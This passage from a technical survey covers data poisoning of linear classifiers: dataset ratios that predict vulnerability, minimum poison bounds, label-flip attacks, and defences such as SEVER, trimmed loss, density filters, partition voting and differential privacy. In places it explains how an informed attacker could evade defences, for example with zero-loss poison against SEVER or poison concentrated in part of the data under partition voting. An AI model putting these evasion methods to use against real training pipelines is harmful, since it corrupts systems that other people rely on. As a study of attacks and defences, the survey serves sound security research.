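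In this model, the size of the permitted range matters only for changing the sign. A real SVM also shortens its weight vector when distant poison would otherwise have a huge loss. Shorter weights shrink the margins of the clean points, so a small movement of the boundary causes more errors. In simulations where the weight could take any value, the error rose gradually once u was large enough, and rose more for classes with a wide spread.

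### Separation, spread and permitted range in real data

For data with many features, Suya and colleagues reduce each point x to the single number w·x, where w is the weight vector of the clean model. They then measure three quantities:

- Sep, the projected separability, is the distance between the two class averages of w·x.
- SD, the projected standard deviation, is the typical spread of w·x within a class. It is the square root of the average variance of the two classes, weighted by class size.
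- Size, the projected constraint size, is the highest value of w·x minus the lowest over all points that the attacker may submit.

Doubling w doubles Sep, SD and Size without changing any predicted label, so the researchers compare datasets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. A dataset should be hard to poison when both ratios are high.

They also prove that, for the hinge loss, no attack can raise the error above

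(clean loss of the clean model) + ε(1 + Size).

This resembles the 2017 bound U(θ), with the clean weights as θ and a cruder limit on the worst loss. In the one-feature example with σ = 1 and u = 20, Size is 40 and the bound is 1.23, but the best attack causes an error of 0.3%. Searching for better weights than the clean ones gave useful but loose bounds at ε = 3%. For the digits 1 and 7, the bound was 20.1% and the strongest attack reached 3.6%. For Dogfish, the bound was 34.9% and the strongest attack reached 8.7%.

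The ratios track the damage fairly well. This table gives them for the SVM, calculated from the test points that the clean model classifies correctly.

| Dataset | Sep/SD | Sep/Size | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 6.25 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 6.92 | 0.24 | 2.7 |
| Adult | 9.65 | 0.33 | 3.2 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.44 | 0.14 | 6.6 |
| Dogfish | 5.14 | 0.05 | 7.9 |
| IMDB | 2.57 | 0.002 | 19.1 |
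| Enron | 1.18 | 0.01 | 31.9 |
| Enron, filtered | 1.18 | 0.01 | 33.1 |

The attacks were too slow to run on IMDB, so the researchers took the increase in error for IMDB from the 2018 tests, in which the defender used filters. An attack might do more harm if the defender used no filter.

Leaving out the misclassified points changes Sep/SD little except on Adult, where including them lowers it from 9.65 to 1.45. That is close to Enron's value and would wrongly suggest that Adult is vulnerable. The researchers argue that the correctly classified points are more informative about new errors, while the full set tracks the total error. Both arguments are reasonable, but Adult is the only dataset with a high base error, so no other dataset in the comparison tests the rule of leaving out misclassified points.

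Changing one dataset gives stronger evidence than comparing different ones. For the digits 1 and 7, the researchers let the attacker use pixel values from 0 to c instead of 0 to 1. Images with values above 1 could not exist, but allowing them increases Size without changing the clean data. As c rose from 1 to 10, Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.02, and the damage rose from 2.4 to 15.6 points.

In another test, they replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images close to it. This lowered Sep/SD from 6.25 to 4.55 and raised the damage to 8.1 points. It also lowered Sep/Size to 0.12, so Size could have caused the increase. But the attacker with c = 2 faced the same Sep/Size and caused only 3.6 points of damage, which suggests that separation has its own effect.

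### What a filter can and cannot change

A norm-based filter reduces Size. A ball of radius r extends over a range of 2r‖w‖ along a weight vector w, so a smaller radius leaves the attacker less room. Suya and colleagues measured the combined effect of the L2 and slab filters.

| Dataset | Poisoned fraction | Increase without filters | Increase with filters | Sep/Size without | Sep/Size with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
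| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 10% | 7.7 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Dogfish | 3% | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Enron | 3% | 31.9 | 25.6 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

(The paper elsewhere gives 8.7% as the total error on Dogfish after poisoning and 7.9 points as the increase, so the Dogfish row may mix the two.)

On Enron, the filters shrank the permitted range roughly tenfold relative to the class separation, but the attack lost only a fifth of its effect. Filters can keep poison out of distant regions, but they cannot move overlapping classes apart, and Enron's Sep/SD was only 1.18 after filtering. The unfiltered digits 4 and 9 have a similar Sep/Size of 0.14 but a Sep/SD of 4.44, and attacks on them added only 6.6 points of error.

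The filters also increased error when there was no attack, doubling it from 1.2% to 2.4% on the digits 1 and 7. This 1.2-point increase is half of what the strongest attack at ε = 3% achieved with no filter.

Size can also overstate the protection, because it measures the permitted range only along the direction of the clean weights. In the 900-feature example, adding the slab to an L2 filter of radius 31 shrinks the permitted range along the informative feature from 66 to 8, but the attacker can still do harm by placing poisoned points about 30 units out along any other feature.

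### Does high dimension explain IMDB?

Steinhardt and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that IMDB is easy to attack because it has a very large number of features, many of them irrelevant. Later results do not support the idea that the number of features alone explains the difference. Enron has about 5,100 features, compared with IMDB's 89,527, and is at least as vulnerable. Every pair of digits has 784 features, yet the attacks added more than twice as much error for 4 and 9 as for 6 and 9. Widening the pixel range increased the damage more than sixfold without adding any features.

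Irrelevant features could still matter by increasing Size. If each feature has its own permitted range, Size is the sum of these ranges, each multiplied by the absolute weight of its feature. Suppose one informative feature has a weight of 1, a range of 10 and class means 4 apart, so Sep/Size is 0.4. Adding 10,000 irrelevant features with the same range, to which training has given small accidental weights of 0.01, adds 1,000 to Size but nothing to the separation, so Sep/Size drops to 0.004. If every feature has a standard deviation of 1, SD rises only from 1 to 1.4.

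IMDB fits this pattern, with the lowest Sep/Size of all the datasets and a Sep/SD about twice Enron's. The conjecture is therefore plausible if irrelevant features make a dataset easier to poison by giving the attacker more room to place poisoning points. Suya and colleagues did not test this directly by removing such features from IMDB and repeating the attacks.

### Better features from a pretrained network

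A defender can also try to increase the separation by training the linear classifier on the outputs of a neural network. Suya and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and ships. They took features from LeNet, a small network, and from several training stages of ResNet-18, a deeper one. The attacker had to keep each feature within the range found in clean data.

Deeper and longer-trained networks gave higher values of both ratios and less damage. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the increase in error. These networks had been trained on trucks and ships, so the researchers repeated the test with networks trained only on the other eight classes. The correlation was then −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size, and longer training was still associated with less damage. Both tests used only a few networks, all trained on clean data, so the approach is promising but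 not an established defence.

Pretrained features alone don't make a dataset hard to poison. Dogfish's features come from a strong image network and separate the classes well, with a Sep/SD of 5.14. But the wide permitted range keeps Sep/Size at 0.05, and the attacks still worked moderately well.

The ratios are also unreliable for comparing different learners. When the attacker could poison the training of a whole neural network, CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 had better ratios than MNIST with a small network, but 3% poison increased its error more, by 13.7 points compared with 9.6 for MNIST.

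### How much poison does a particular classifier require?

An attacker who wants one specific bad classifier can calculate a minimum amount of poison before building any attack. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call a target weight vector w reachable if some set of poisoned points makes the total gradient zero there. The KKT attack relies on the same condition. If g is the average gradient of the clean loss at w, and there is no penalty on the weights, the condition is

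g + ε × (average gradient of the poisoned points) = 0.

Taking the dot product of both sides with w turns this into an equation between single numbers. A poisoned point with margin t then contributes −t under the hinge loss if t is below 1, and nothing if t is above 1. Its contribution is never lower than −1, so the poison can balance the clean data only if

ε ≥ w·g.

For logistic regression, the contribution is −t/(1 + eᵗ), which is at least about −0.278, so the requirement becomes ε ≥ 3.6 × (w·g). Lu and colleagues work out the logistic case, and the hinge case follows from their general theorem.

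This minimum exists because moving a point further away cannot make it support the target more strongly. A point that the target correctly classifies with great confidence has almost no gradient, and a point that it misclassifies pulls the trained classifier away from the target.

In the one-dimensional example from the discussion of certificates, the clean points lie at +1 and −1, and every negative weight misclassifies all of them. For a target weight of −s, each clean point has margin −s, and w·g equals s under the hinge loss.

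| Target weight | Minimum ε, hinge loss | Poison position for label +1 | Minimum ε, logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | −1 | 263% |
| −0.1 | 10% | −10 | 19% |
| −0.03 | 3% | −33.3 | 5.5% |

All three targets give the same wrong labels, but the shorter ones need far less poison. That poison must lie correspondingly further from the origin, because the hinge loss requires it to have a margin of 1 at the minimum ε. If a filter keeps every poisoned point within 10 of the origin, an attacker with 3% poison cannot produce any of these targets.

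If the attacker can use any point and w·g is not zero, the converse of the theorem also holds, so an amount of poison ε above the threshold always makes the target reachable. If w·g is negative, any positive amount is enough. With a filter in place, ε must still reach the threshold, but reaching it may not be enough.

Lu and colleagues used gradient canceling, a generalised KKT attack, to test the threshold on a small two-feature dataset. Logistic regression classified the clean data perfectly, and every target had 0% accuracy. The attack reduced accuracy to zero only when ε reached the calculated threshold.

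An attack can do a lot of harm without reaching its target exactly. In a test of logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, the target would have lowered accuracy by 71 points. The two-class formula puts the threshold for reaching it at 115% poison, and the proven limit for ten classes is about a quarter of that. Yet the attack lowered accuracy by about 23 points with 3% poison and by 64 points with 10%.

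Those attacks could use values that do not occur in real images. When the researchers confined the poison to the range of the clean data, the accuracy loss shrank to 11 points with 3% poison and 27 points with 10%. The permitted region therefore had a large effect here too, even with the same clean data and target.

### When the attacker can only change labels

Resistance can also vary between test points within one dataset. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* measures it for an attacker who can change training labels but not features, and who wants one chosen input to be misclassified. That input's robustness is the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the input the attacker's label. In one example, changing two labels out of more than a thousand was enough for a handwritten 0 to be classified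 as a 4.

The proof that this number is hard to compute uses vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Each point becomes a training example with label −1 and a feature of its own. Each link becomes an example with label +1 that has the features of both its endpoints, plus one feature that all the link examples share. The chosen input has only this shared feature, and the attacker wants it labelled −1.

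For a classifier with no constant term, the shared feature must then have a negative weight. A link can keep its label +1 only if at least one endpoint has a positive weight, and that endpoint's own label must change. Changing the link's label instead never reduces the number of changes needed, so the smallest set of changes corresponds to the smallest vertex cover. The published sketch also allows a constant term, and a large negative constant would let the attacker succeed without changing any labels. Adding enough training examples at the origin with label +1 prevents this.

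Because exact answers are impractical for large datasets, the paper computes two bounds:

1. For the upper bound, add many copies of the chosen input with the attacker's label and train a classifier. If it gives the input that label, count the original training points it misclassifies. Changing those labels would be sufficient.
2. For the lower bound, divide the training data into small groups, find the exact minimum for each group and add the results. A classifier that works for the whole dataset also works for every group, so the sum cannot exceed the true answer.

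Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% to about 31% of the training labels. The lower bounds were usually much weaker, averaging less than one label on 11 of the datasets.

| Dataset | Training points | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 4 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Clothing images, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 |
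| Emotion in text, features from a language model | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 |

The small groups probably explain many of the low values. If a group has fewer points than features, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels in it, so the group's minimum is zero.

A high upper bound is not clear evidence of safety either. It counts every training label the classifier gets wrong, including those no linear classifier could have fitted before the attack. The highest average, 31% on a set of loan records, may therefore partly reflect overlapping classes.

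The definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, so training may not find it. When the researchers changed the labels identified by the upper bound and retrained, the chosen input received the attacker's label at least 93% of the time on eight datasets, but only 17% of the time on the handwritten digits, where the upper bound was lowest.

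## Which defences hold up better than a norm-based filter?

Concentrated poison can pass a norm-based filter because each point is within the limits, even though the points together greatly distort the classifier. Some defences look for this combined effect, and others train the classifier so that a few points cannot change it much. SEVER, a defence of the first kind, did clearly better than norm-based filters on the Enron emails. Voting among separately trained models gives a stronger guarantee, but only against very small amounts of poison.

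### The lowest error a defence can guarantee

No defence can remove all the damage. Suppose a share ε of the clean examples are identical, and the attacker adds a copy of each with the opposite label. Both labels are then equally common for this input, so the defender cannot tell from the training set which is right, and a wrong guess gives an error of ε. Klivans, Long and Servedio (2009), in *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, cite a general result by Kearns and Li that no learner can guarantee an error of α if the attacker's share of the training set exceeds α/(1 + α). Here the attacker's share is ε/(1 + ε), so the guaranteed error cannot be lower than ε.

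A classifier that guesses at random on the disputed input is wrong half the time, which lowers the error from ε to ε/2. Li (2026) proves in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning* that no learner can guarantee an error below ε/2, even if the clean data form regular clusters with a clear margin between the classes. With 3% poison, the limits are 3% without random guessing and 1.5% with it, so they don't rule out a defence with a much lower error than the 23.7% on Enron.

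A defender can come close to the limit simply by choosing the linear classifier that makes the fewest errors on the whole training set, including the poison. If some classifier gets every clean point right, it makes at most εn errors, all on poison. The chosen classifier makes no more than that, so even if all its errors fall on clean points, it misclassifies at most a share ε of them. The position of the poison does not affect this bound, because each error counts once however far the point lies from the decision boundary, whereas the hinge loss on a misclassified point grows with that distance.

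Finding this classifier is NP-hard in the worst case. The rule also limits only training error. Enron has more features than emails, so a linear classifier can probably fit every label, including the poisoned ones, and still do badly on new mail.

In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who replaces a share η of the clean points. The fewest-errors rule then guarantees only an error rate of at most 2η, because the classifier may be wrong on both the points the attacker removed and an equal number of those that remain. Their method gets arbitrarily close to η. In each round, it takes a weighted vote of candidate classifiers, then shifts weight towards candidates that disagree with the vote by more than the amount of poison needed to explain the data. The final classifier uses the vote from a randomly chosen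 round.

The method is efficient if the defender has a subroutine that solves the fewest-errors problem. Another version doesn't need the subroutine, but it works only for normally distributed data and some other distributions, and it requires a clean sample without labels. For a linear classifier on normal data, this version's running time grows roughly like d^(1/α²), where d is the number of features and α is the permitted excess over η. With MNIST's 784 features and α = 0.1, that is 784^100. The method therefore shows what is possible in principle, but this version is too slow to run on MNIST at that accuracy.

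### Filters that look for excess variance

Poison does the most harm when its points all pull in roughly the same direction, and this raises the variance of the data in that direction. The 2009 algorithm of Klivans, Long and Servedio looks for this effect:

1. Find the direction w in which the sum of (w·x)² over the training points is largest.
2. If the sum is no larger than clean data could plausibly produce, go to step 4.
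3. Otherwise, discard the points with a large (w·x)² and return to step 1.
4. Average yx over the remaining points and use the result as the weight vector.

The proof shows that step 3 discards mostly poison. Suppose there are m training points with d features, and the clean ones are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1. The clean points then contribute little to the sum in any direction, and no point can contribute more than 1, so a large sum requires many poisoned points far out in that direction. Each pass discards at least 4m log(m)/d poisoned points and at most 6d log(m) clean ones. When m is much larger than d², nearly all the discarded points are poisoned.

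Learning theorists usually state such results as how high the noise rate η (the attacker's share of the training set) can be while the learner still reaches a target error α. The table compares several methods. Its last column sets all unknown constants to 1, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | Assumption about clean inputs | Noise rate tolerated | For α = 10%, d = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
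| Training on small random subsamples | None | α/d | 0.01% |
| Averaging after removing pairs of points that are too close | Uniform on a sphere | α/(d log(d/α))^(1/4) | 1.1% |
| Variance filter, 2009 | Uniform on a sphere | α²/log(d/α) | 0.1% |
| Variance filter with boosting, 2009 | Isotropic log-concave | α³/log²(d/α) | 0.001% |
| Variance filter in narrowing bands, 2013 | Isotropic log-concave | α | At most 9%, the theoretical limit |

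An isotropic distribution has mean zero and the same variance in every direction. A log-concave distribution has a single peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially, as the normal distribution does. At this size, the older rule against close pairs appears to do better than the 2009 filter. The 2009 filter does better only with far more features, because the rate it tolerates falls just logarithmically with the number of features, d.

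*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) describes the last method in the table. The method starts with a rough classifier and uses only the points in a narrow band around its boundary. Within the band, it gives less weight to points that cause excess variance, then minimises a hinge loss scaled to the band's width. The new classifier has a smaller error, so the next band can be narrower. Because the method ignores points outside the band, an attacker cannot use distant poison to pull the boundary. The method reaches the theoretical limit up to a constant.

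All these guarantees also assume that some linear classifier labels every clean point correctly. None of the four datasets meets the conditions exactly. Word counts, for example, are whole numbers and mostly zero, and even an SVM trained on clean data misclassifies 12% of IMDB reviews.

Some results assume that the data has a margin, meaning that no clean point lies within a distance γ of the correct boundary. Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, prove that if a margin is the only assumption, no learner that minimises a convex loss, as an SVM does, can tolerate a noise rate above the order of αγ. Shen (2024), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, assumes both a margin and log-concave clusters. The method weights the points so that the weighted variance is small in every direction, then minimises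 the weighted hinge loss. If the margin is wide enough, the noise rate it tolerates does not depend on the target error.

That rate is at most 1/2³², or one poisoned point in about 4.3 billion, so the theorem does not allow even one poisoned point in any of the four datasets. It also requires more than seven trillion training examples for 784 features, a 1% error and 95% confidence. Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, extend the method to classifiers that use only a few features, with a rate of at most 1/2²⁸. They say more careful constants would allow 1/(512k²) for data with k clusters, or about 0.05% for two clusters.

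Li argues that such low rates come partly from using variance. Suppose the clean data have standard deviation 1 in some direction and the attacker controls 1% of the points. Poison at a distance of 10 adds 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the variance, an increase that can also come from clean points that are unusually spread out. A test that averages fourth powers detects the poison easily, because it adds 0.01 × 10⁴ = 100 to an average that is about 3 for clean, normally distributed data.

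In the 900-feature example, a variance test forced a 3% attacker to stay within about 4.3 of the class centre, and the poison could still shift the average by 0.25. A fourth-power test that permits a doubling would reduce the distance to about 2.9 and the shift to about 0.16. The gain is modest, and the computation grows steeply with higher powers. Li's lower bounds apply only to this family of methods, so a different kind of algorithm might do better.

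Results for yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears in an email, came later. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first fully polynomial-time method for the case where every combination of features is equally likely, which is far from true of words in real emails. The method guarantees an error of the order of a small power of the noise rate η, and the proven power is 1/25 when only the labels are wrong. Ignoring constants, a noise rate of 3% then gives an error bound of 87%, which is worse than guessing.

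### SEVER

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, apply the variance test to the gradients of a trained model instead of the inputs, so the test looks only at points that pull on the weights. The loop has five steps:

1. Train the classifier on the current training set.
2. Calculate each point's gradient at the trained weights and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these centred gradients vary most.
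4. Score each point by the squared length of its centred gradient along that direction.
5. Discard the points with the highest scores and return to step 1.

The theoretical version of the loop ends when the variance is small enough, but in the experiments it runs for a fixed number of rounds, separately for each class.

In the 900-feature example, all five filters rated a cluster of 300 poisoned points as normal, although it lay at −12 on the informative feature and 28 on an irrelevant one. For a strongly regularised SVM, every point's gradient is −yx. In the positive class, the variance of these gradients in the direction of the cluster is about 53, whereas with only the 5,000 clean points it would not exceed about 2 in any direction. SEVER gives each poisoned point a score of about 870 and a typical clean point about 4, so it removes the whole cluster.

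The guarantee requires clean gradients with a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. The final weights then nearly minimise the clean loss, meaning its gradient there is at most of order σ√ε. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the attacker can shift the weights by about σ√ε/λ, compared with the earlier damage bound of εR/λ. R grows with the number of features, but σ need not. In the example, σ√ε is 0.17 and εR is 0.9.

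Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a weaker result for the hinge loss, where the loss exceeds the best possible by at most an amount of order ε^(1/4). At ε = 3%, ε^(1/4) is 0.42, which is too large to guarantee a useful spam filter, so the experiments are the main evidence for SEVER on classification.

They tested it on Enron using Koh and colleagues' attack method with 96 combinations of settings. The baselines discarded the same number of points but scored them by other rules, such as distance from the mean, loss or gradient length. The table gives each defence's test error under the attack that harmed it most.

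| Poisoned fraction | SEVER, two rounds | SEVER, three rounds | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3% | – | about 3% |
| 1% | 7.3% | – | 13.4% to 20.5% |
| 3% | 13.5% | at most 7.4% on the six attacks retested | higher than SEVER's 13.5% |

With 3% of the data poisoned, 42 of the 48 attacks examined never raised the error above 7%, but the other six did much more harm. In those six, the model trained in the first round classified some of the poisoned points correctly, so these points had no gradient and SEVER missed them. After SEVER removed other poisoned points, the model changed and the missed points began to affect training, but a third round caught them.

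These results are much better than the 23.7% that the best attack achieved against the five filters of Koh and colleagues, but the two tests are not directly comparable. SEVER discarded about 10% of each class, twice as much as those filters did, in case the attacker put all the poison in the smaller class. The researchers also set this amount using the true ε, which a defender would not know, and chose the third round after seeing which attacks succeeded.

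The attacks were not designed for SEVER either. The researchers tuned the settings of an existing attack to hurt SEVER as much as possible, but the attack did not constrain the variance of the gradients. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) found that SEVER greatly weakened the paper's own attack on MNIST, and suggests that beating SEVER may require such a constraint. Lu and colleagues report that SEVER also weakened gradient canceling on every model they tried. This is a demanding test, because *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) treats gradient canceling as the strongest threat to models built on fixed features. When Lu and colleagues kept the poison within the range of the clean data, gradient canceling became harder to stop but also did less harm.

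The two-feature example from the section on min-max attacks shows how an informed attacker might exploit the hinge loss to evade SEVER. Poison at (−6.2, −6.95) made the model misclassify the 10% minority group. The poison has a margin of exactly 1 under the trained model, so its hinge loss is zero. If SEVER treats such points as having no gradient, the largest gradients belong to the minority group, and SEVER discards clean data.

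A smoothed hinge loss would prevent the poison from evading SEVER this way. At the trained weights, the gradients of the poison and the clean points must cancel. The poison makes up 3% of the data and the misclassified minority 10%, so each poisoned point must have a gradient more than three times as large as that of each minority point. SEVER would then give the poison the higher scores. More generally, a small group of points can outweigh a larger one only if its points have larger gradients, which SEVER is designed to detect.

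### Trimmed loss

Trimmed-loss methods search for the part of the training set that a single model fits best. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) describes one such method, Trim, which Jagielski and colleagues developed for regression. The defender guesses what fraction of the data is poisoned and trains a model on a random subset that leaves out that fraction. The defender then keeps the points with the lowest loss under this model, retrains on them, and repeats until the subset stops changing. Unlike the loss filter, Trim can bring back points it discarded in an earlier round.

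Trim's performance depends heavily on the guessed fraction of poisoned data. Müller and colleagues poisoned three regression datasets at a rate of 4% and tried guesses from 0% to 10%. Low guesses left poison in the data, and high ones removed useful points. Their version, iTrim, searches for the right fraction. They tested it on 26 datasets and concluded that it was effective against the attacks they considered, but these were all attacks on regression.

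In classification, decoy-parameter attacks are a serious problem for Trim because the poison has a low loss by design. In the two-feature example, the best possible subset discards the poisoned 3% of points and leaves every remaining point with zero loss, but Trim doesn't find it. Its first random subset contains about the same share of poison as the full set, so the model trained on it misclassifies the minority group. Trim then discards part of that group and keeps the poison, and retraining gives the same weights.

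Ding, Yang and Huang (2020), in *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks*, prove that finding the best subset of points to keep is NP-complete even in a very simple case, where the defender drops a fixed number of points and separates the rest from the origin with the widest possible margin. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a dataset. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of opposite points, and the defender must drop one point from each pair, which amounts to choosing a value for that variable. Each condition in the puzzle becomes another point, which the classifier can separate with the required margin only if the chosen values satisfy that condition.

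They also show that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best margin in time polynomial in both the size of the data and the precision. This leaves open whether a fast algorithm could always get within, say, 10% of the best margin. The result is also about worst-case datasets, and real ones may be easier.

### Removing points from sparse regions

DBSCAN clusters points by density. It counts each point's neighbours within a chosen radius, joins neighbouring dense points into clusters, and treats the rest as outliers. A defender can also discard small, isolated clusters, which a nearest-neighbour filter would accept. According to Ding and colleagues, an earlier study of SVMs found that DBSCAN identified most of the poison.

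The approach assumes that the clean data are dense. Ding and colleagues prove that the amount of data this requires depends on the doubling dimension rather than the number of features. A dataset has doubling dimension ρ if the points in any ball can be covered by 2^ρ balls of half its radius. Points on a flat sheet have a low doubling dimension even if each point has 900 features.

Halving the radius can therefore require up to 2^ρ times as many balls, and enough data to fill them. This factor is 32 for ρ = 5 but about a million for ρ = 20. DBSCAN cannot work on the 900-feature example because all the features vary independently, and a poisoned point can be as close to the clean points as they are to each other. Handwritten digits vary in fewer independent ways, so DBSCAN should work better on them.

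The detectors in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* use density in the opposite way and flag points that are too close together. Beta Poisoning builds each poisoned point as a weighted sum of several examples from the class it attacks, then adjusts the weights to move the point to where that class is densest. Because the points all move towards the same density peak, they form the tight cluster that the detectors flag.

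The detectors scored highly in tests that varied their settings but not the attacker's strategy. An attacker who knew about the detectors could stop each point at a different distance from the peak, or add a penalty for placing points close together.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

Partition voting guarantees that no attack up to a certain size can change a prediction, without assuming anything about the data. The defender divides the training set into non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote on every new input. The rule that assigns a point to a part must depend only on the point itself. If it depended on the order of the data, one inserted point could move all the later ones into different parts.

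Suppose 101 models vote 80 to 21 that an email is spam. Each poisoned point reaches only one model, so it can change at most one vote, even if it controls that model. Twenty-nine poisoned points could narrow the vote to 51 to 50 in favour of spam, and a thirtieth could reverse it. In general, fewer than L/2 poisoned points cannot overturn a lead of L votes.

This guarantee applies to a single prediction, because the lead differs between inputs. Another email might split the models 52 to 49, and two poisoned points could change its label. To summarise a whole test set, researchers measure the share of inputs that the models classify correctly with a large enough lead. This certified accuracy is a valid lower limit on the accuracy under attack. It may be too pessimistic, because it is calculated as though the attacker could choose a separate set of poisoned points for each input, when the attacker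 must use the same set for all of them. Lu and colleagues note that the method was designed for single predictions but is easy to use against indiscriminate attacks.

The number of poisoned points this defence withstands depends on the number of models, not on the size of the dataset. Even a unanimous vote of 101 models withstands only 50 points, which is 0.4% of MNIST-1-7 and 0.2% of IMDB. At ε = 3%, the attacker has 390 points on MNIST-1-7, so the defender needs at least 781 models that all agree, each trained on about 17 images.

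Collecting more data does not help. The number of models must exceed 2εn, so the average model gets fewer than 1/(2ε) clean points, whatever n is. When ε is 3%, that is fewer than 17 points. If the correct label typically wins 80% of the vote to 20%, the limit falls to about 10. Models trained on 10 images might still distinguish a 1 from a 7, but a model trained on 10 movie reviews with 89,527 features is unlikely to learn much about ratings.

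If the attacker adds more points than the guarantee covers, voting may help the attack, because it needs to corrupt only 51 of the 101 models. On MNIST-1-7, concentrating the 390 points in the data for those 51 models would make them about 6% of each part, twice the overall fraction. An attacker who knows the assignment rule could make small changes to each point until it landed in the intended part.

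### Adding randomness to training

Randomised smoothing over labels protects predictions against an attacker who can change labels but not features. The defender makes many copies of the training set, flips each label in each copy with a fixed probability, trains a model on every copy, and takes the majority vote. Because many labels are already flipped at random, a small number of deliberate flips has little effect on the vote.

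For example, suppose the defender flips each label with probability 40%, and 99.9% of the models would agree on a prediction if there were no attack. The attacker then changes 50 labels. In each copy of the training data, the average number of those 50 that show the attacker's label rises from 20 to 30, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 in both cases. The two distributions overlap enough that a prediction made by 0.1% of the models before the attack cannot reach 50% afterwards, so the majority vote stays the same.

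To withstand 390 changed labels at the same level of agreement, the defender would have to flip more than 46% of the labels at random. The labels would then carry very little information, yet almost all the models would still have to agree. Like partition voting, this method protects against a small number of changes but not against changes to a fixed percentage of a large dataset.

Differential privacy, a standard developed to protect personal data, limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Training is differentially private with parameter a if adding or removing one point changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(a). For k poisoned points, the factor is at most exp(ak). An outcome can be any set of models, such as all those with an error above 10%, so the guarantee covers the whole classifier.

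Suppose private training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing such a bad model. With a = 0.1, that chance stays below one half for up to 62 poisoned points. Keeping it below one half for 390 points would require a to be below 0.016. A smaller a requires more random noise in training, which may make the model inaccurate even without an attack.

A common way to achieve differential privacy is to shorten large gradients and add random noise at every training step. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) explains why this might also help against poisoning in practice. According to the paper, poisoned gradients in indiscriminate attacks should be much longer than clean ones and point in nearly the opposite direction. Shortening them removes the advantage in length but not the shared direction. An attack that has passed an L2 filter already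 relies mostly on direction, so shortening its gradients may not weaken it much.

### Comparing the defences

For a linear classifier facing 3% poison, SEVER has the best test results, though it still needs testing against an attack with a limit on gradient variance. Partition voting is the better choice if the defender can be confident that the attacker controls only a few dozen points. A defender could also combine the two by running SEVER within each part, since the voting guarantee holds for any training method.

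| Defence | Proven guarantee | Evidence from tests | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance filter | Error of the order of η for isotropic log-concave data with perfect linear labels | Theoretical work | Real data break the assumptions |
| SEVER | Nearly minimises the clean loss if clean gradients have limited variance | At most 7.4% error on the hardest Enron attacks with 3% poison, after a third round | Repeated training, and the defender must choose how much to remove |
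| Trimmed loss | None for finding the best subset, which is NP-complete even in a simple SVM case | Good results on regression with the right guess of ε | Can discard clean minority groups |
| DBSCAN | Clean regions are dense if there is enough data for the doubling dimension | Found most of the poison in an earlier SVM study | Fails when many features vary independently |
| Beta Poisoning detectors | None | Perfect or nearly perfect against the original attack | Rely on features of one attack |
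| Partition voting | Each prediction withstands fewer than half as many points as its lead in votes | Beat interval certificates on MNIST with flipped labels | Each model sees little data |
| Smoothing over labels | Each prediction withstands a limited number of changed labels | No results on the four datasets here | Noisy labels, and no protection against changed features |
| Differential privacy | Limits the probability of a bad model for a given number of points | No results on the four datasets here | Noise lowers accuracy |
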